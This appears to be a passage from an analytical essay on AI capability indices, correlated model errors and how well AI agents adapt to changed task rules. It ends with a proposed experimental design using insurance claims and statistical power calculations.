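A widely used capability score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI. It uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried out on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model gets one number for its capability (C), and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty (D) and one for how steeply scores rise with capability (α). The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

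1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If α is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88 percent. Because the method estimates difficulty as well as capability, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, but the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these numbers are unrelated to human IQ scores.

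A single number summarizes a model's benchmark performance fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, just as Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single dimension explained 90 percent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The usual figure for people's scores on mental tests is 40 to 60 percent. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a larger but less complete set of scores, the figure is about half.

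These percentages depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, and differences in release date inflate them because newer models are better at almost everything. If two otherwise unrelated skills each correlate .7 with release date, they will correlate .7 × .7 = .49 with each other, just as shoe size and reading ability correlate among children of different ages. After Krakauer removed the time trend, the main dimension still explained 77 percent. So the general factor doesn't only reflect newer models being better, although 19 models are too few to estimate its size precisely.

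A strong general factor could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability helps with many kinds of tasks. In the contingent case, the skills are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Both cases would produce similar benchmark scores. But the difference matters when a task changes, because a deep ability should help with changes that developers didn't prepare for, and a collection of separately trained skills might not.

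Epoch AI found a weak second dimension in the scores. Models with high values on it are good at agent tasks and worse at vision and advanced math. Anthropic's Claude models had the highest values, which fits the company's focus on coding agents. This is modest evidence for the contingent case. Similarly, coaching can raise a child's score on an intelligence test without making the child much better at anything else. But children rarely get years of coaching on every test in use, whereas developers can train their models for any well-known benchmark.

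### What capability scores predict

Capability scores predict some results that weren't used to calculate them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of this length, a correlation of about .92. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a single benchmark of hard science questions, explained 75 percent. For 53 models, *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of .93 between the Epoch index and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

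Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether an average of other benchmarks could predict scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work. The average explained 77 percent of the variation across 96 model configurations, while release timing and model scale alone explained 46 percent. Each prediction could draw on the other three work benchmarks, so some of its accuracy may come from tests of similar work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found that benchmarks written for particular occupations also predicted scores on more realistic tasks from the same occupations, with an average rank correlation of .67. In most cases they predicted those scores at least as well as general benchmarks did.

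These correlations are far higher than the .16 recently found between people's GMA and job performance, but the wide range of models tested inflates them. METR's results cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* points out that models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. A company usually chooses among recent models, which are much closer together. In Ho and colleagues' estimates, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were about one unit apart. If a company's candidates are only a quarter as spread out as the full set, the range-restriction formula used for job applicants reduces a correlation of .92 to about .51.

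None of these outcomes is adaptation. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, success on the original tasks correlated at .9 or higher with success on the altered tasks, but the altered tasks were versions of the original ones. This is like predicting how well a clerk will work in the afternoon from how well the same clerk worked that morning, which is easier than predicting it from an ability test taken months earlier.

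In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their reliability score combines how consistently an agent performs, how well it predicts its own failures, and how much of its success it keeps when tools break, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. But they identify consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of research, so their result is not good evidence that agents' ability to cope with changed conditions has lagged behind accuracy.

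### Models as a sample

When psychologists find a correlation in a random sample of people, they can estimate how far it is likely to be from the correlation in the population. AI models are not a random sample of anything. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train most of them on overlapping text from the internet, and optimize them for known benchmarks.

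Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random picks. People would also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies correlated .77 on average, compared with a typical .1 to .3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

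Choosing models from different companies doesn't stop them from making the same errors. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of multiple-choice results, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, other things being equal. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models tended to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction, and that models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

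Shared mistakes matter for adaptation because a single change could make every model fail at once. If all the models learned how a program works from the same web pages, the highest scorer might fail along with the rest when a new version contradicts those pages. Past correlations between capability and performance would not predict this.

Related models also provide less information than their number suggests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for observations that come in similar groups. If n observations fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation within a group, they are worth about

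n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a researcher tests 40 models, five from each of eight families, and ρ is .5. The 40 models are then worth about 13. The formula is for averages, so it is only a rough guide to correlations, but the loss of precision can be large. With 40 independent models, an observed correlation of .3 between capability and adaptation would be compatible with true values from about 0 to .56. With 13, the range is −.30 to .73.

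### Old habits, overconfidence and choking

Of the explanations for why abler people's performance drops more when a task changes, reliance on old routines applies best to AI. Training gives an agent assumptions about how computer systems usually behave, and the models that Lv and colleagues trained kept using familiar tools after being told in writing not to.

A clerk forms habits in one office, whereas an AI agent brings assumptions from the many systems in its training data. How unusual a new system is may therefore affect the agent more than how much it differs from the old one. If an insurer replaced unusual in-house software with a standard product, its clerks would have to unlearn their habits, but the agent might do better than before because the new software is more like the software in its training data.

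Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a long-established test of mental flexibility. The model matches cards by color, shape or number and is told only whether each match is right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. The models did better on this test than on tests of abstract reasoning and spatial working memory, and more of them reached the range of the 11 human participants. Weaker models working from images sometimes stopped following a rule they had found, or went back to one that feedback had already ruled out.

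The measure of returns to rejected rules counts any rule that the model has ruled out since the last change, including ones it was not using before the change, so a return doesn't necessarily reflect an old habit. The main score, which is five divided by the number of guesses needed to complete a rule, doesn't isolate the effect of old habits either. Someone who needs ten guesses scores .5, whether they kept using the old rule or were slow to find the new one.

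Researchers need separate evidence of overconfidence. For example, they can ask an agent how likely it is to have succeeded and compare its answer with the results, as Rabanser and colleagues do. If an agent's success rate falls from 90 to 60 percent after a change but its confidence stays at 90 percent, it has become overconfident by 30 points, but that could be because it missed the change. To support the argument about success and complacency, researchers would have to show that stronger models check their work less because they are more confident. In Singh and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 recognized changes about as often as the much weaker Grok-4.20, so those tests showed no sign of complacency.

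There is even less reason to assume that AI agents choke. The explanation for choking in people depends on working memory, which seems to limit people and models in different ways. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, participants searched boxes for hidden tokens and had to avoid boxes they had already ruled out. People scored .90 from memory and .98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several did very badly when the boxes appeared only as images. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from .63 to .99 when the researchers added text describing the same situation.

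For eight of the ten models, the conditions that people found hard were not reliably harder than the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the exceptions, so newer models may be more like people in this respect. A drop in an agent's performance on a harder task therefore isn't evidence of choking. To show choking, researchers would have to vary the pressure itself, for example by telling some agents that any mistake will have serious consequences, and find that this hurts stronger models more than weaker ones.

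### Relearning depends on memory

A person who works out new rules on one job usually remembers them on the next, but many AI agents start each job with no memory of the last one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of its state. Unless the harness saves what the agent learned about a change and supplies it in the next job, the agent has to discover the same change again each time.

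Suppose a change causes 15 extra failures in every 100 jobs. An agent without memory will still be failing at that rate a month later unless someone updates its instructions or retrains it. An agent that can save notes might record the new rule after a few failures, and every copy of it could then read the note, which is much faster than people can share what they learn. Reacquisition adaptation from job to job therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and a capability score for the model alone can't predict it.

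A record of past events isn't enough, because the agent still has to work out the rule. When Haznitrama and colleagues let people see their earlier card matches, the average score rose only from .78 to .84. Notes that restated the current guess about the rule seemed to help some models a little on the hardest version, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

Memory can also preserve rules that no longer apply. In Niessen and Lang's experiments, people who tried to remember the old landing rules broke the new ones more often. An agent with a saved note that small claims need no receipt may keep approving them without one after the company starts requiring receipts. A more capable agent might write more useful notes, so its performance might drop more when they go out of date.

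### Choosing a system and planning for its losses

Suppose an insurer is choosing between two hypothetical systems that would each handle 1,000 claims a day. The table shows how many claims each gets right before and after an unannounced rule change.

| System | Before | After | Loss | Share of earlier success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 700 | 200 | 78% |
| B | 750 | 680 | 70 | 91% |

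System A is better if the company wants the most correct decisions under the new rules, and System B is better if it wants the smallest drop in correct decisions when the rules change. System B also keeps a larger share of its earlier success, which is how Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness.

As with Ana's unchecked decisions, the loss matters when the company has planned around normal performance. Suppose the insurer employs just enough reviewers to fix the usual number of mistakes, which is 100 a day with System A and 250 with System B. After the change, 200 of A's mistakes get past the reviewers and only 70 of B's. If each mistake costs $10 to fix and $100 when it reaches a customer, the daily costs are:

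| System | Normal day | Day after a change |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| B | $2,500 | $9,500 |

System A saves $1,500 on a normal day but costs $11,500 more on a day when the rules have changed and nobody has responded. It is cheaper overall unless more than about 12 percent of days are like this. If the company can bring in extra reviewers as soon as the rules change, A is cheaper every day, because it always makes fewer mistakes.

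In Singh and colleagues' tests, stronger models usually did better than weaker ones on altered tasks, but the drop in their performance was not clearly larger or smaller. A capability score is therefore more likely to help with choosing a system than with deciding how many reviewers to have on call.

### A test borrowed from the human experiments

To test the inference better, researchers would fix a capability score in advance and exclude any benchmark that resembles the test. They would also need to record which version of the score they used. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), one popular index has had three named versions since 2024, and its publisher has rescaled it at least five more times without changing the name. Rescaling changed typical scores for the same models by 12 to 44 percent.

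Each run could then consist of 20 insurance claims. In one group of runs, the rules would change without warning after the tenth claim. In a second group, the rules would never change. In a third, the new rules would apply from the start, to show whether experience with the old rules worsens performance under the new ones. The tank game included neither of these comparison groups. They are easier to arrange with AI than with people, because fresh copies of the same system can take part in all three groups.

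The researchers should try several kinds of change, such as a new approval rule, a renamed tool, a tool that silently returns wrong values and a new order of priorities, since training on one kind of disturbance did little for others in Lv and colleagues' experiments. Agents should have persistent memory if they will have it in deployment, and running them without it as well would show how much it helps. The terms from the human research would then have these meanings:

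| Term | Meaning in the AI test |
|---|---|
| Baseline performance | Success rate on the first claim |
| Skill acquisition | Improvement per claim before the change |
| Post-change level | Average success rate on claims 11 to 20 |
| Transition adaptation | Success rate on claim 11, minus the rate on claim 11 in runs without a change |
| Reacquisition adaptation | Improvement per claim after the change, minus improvement per claim before it |

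Runs without a change serve as the baseline, in place of Lang and Bliese's straight-line projection. If the agent carries nothing over from one claim to the next, skill acquisition and reacquisition should both be close to zero, and any immediate loss will last. The researchers should report the performance level, the immediate loss and the recovery separately, because a single average could hide the difference between Systems A and B.

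To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 13-point difference between A's loss of 20 percentage points and B's loss of 7, a test of a single claim would need about 330 independent runs of each system with the change and 330 without it. Repeated runs of the same few tasks aren't independent. If the researchers ran each task five times and results on the same task correlated .5, they could need up to three times as many runs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which the true standard errors were about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the ones that ignored such grouping.

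Finding enough models would be harder. The table shows how many independent models a study would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation between the capability score and a result of the test.

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| .9 | 7 |
| .5 | 29 |
| .3 | 85 |

A handful of models may therefore be enough to show that capability predicts performance after a change, if the correlation is as high as in Singh and colleagues' tests. Detecting a modest correlation between capability and the drop in performance would take dozens of models, and more if they are closely related. Developers often don't publish a model's ancestry, but researchers can estimate it from the model's output. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes one method, PhyloLM, which compares the first few characters of models' responses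 much as a biologist compares genes.

With 30 models, four kinds of change and 330 runs in every group, the full design requires 89,100 runs of 20 claims each. A smaller alternative is to save one model at several stages of its training and put every version through the same changes. This comes close to giving one model several levels of general ability, which researchers can't do with a person. They could use one set of runs to find tasks on which the earlier and later versions perform equally well, and a separate set to measure how much each version's performance drops when those tasks change. If the later version's performance still dropped more, the reason could not be that it performed better before the change.
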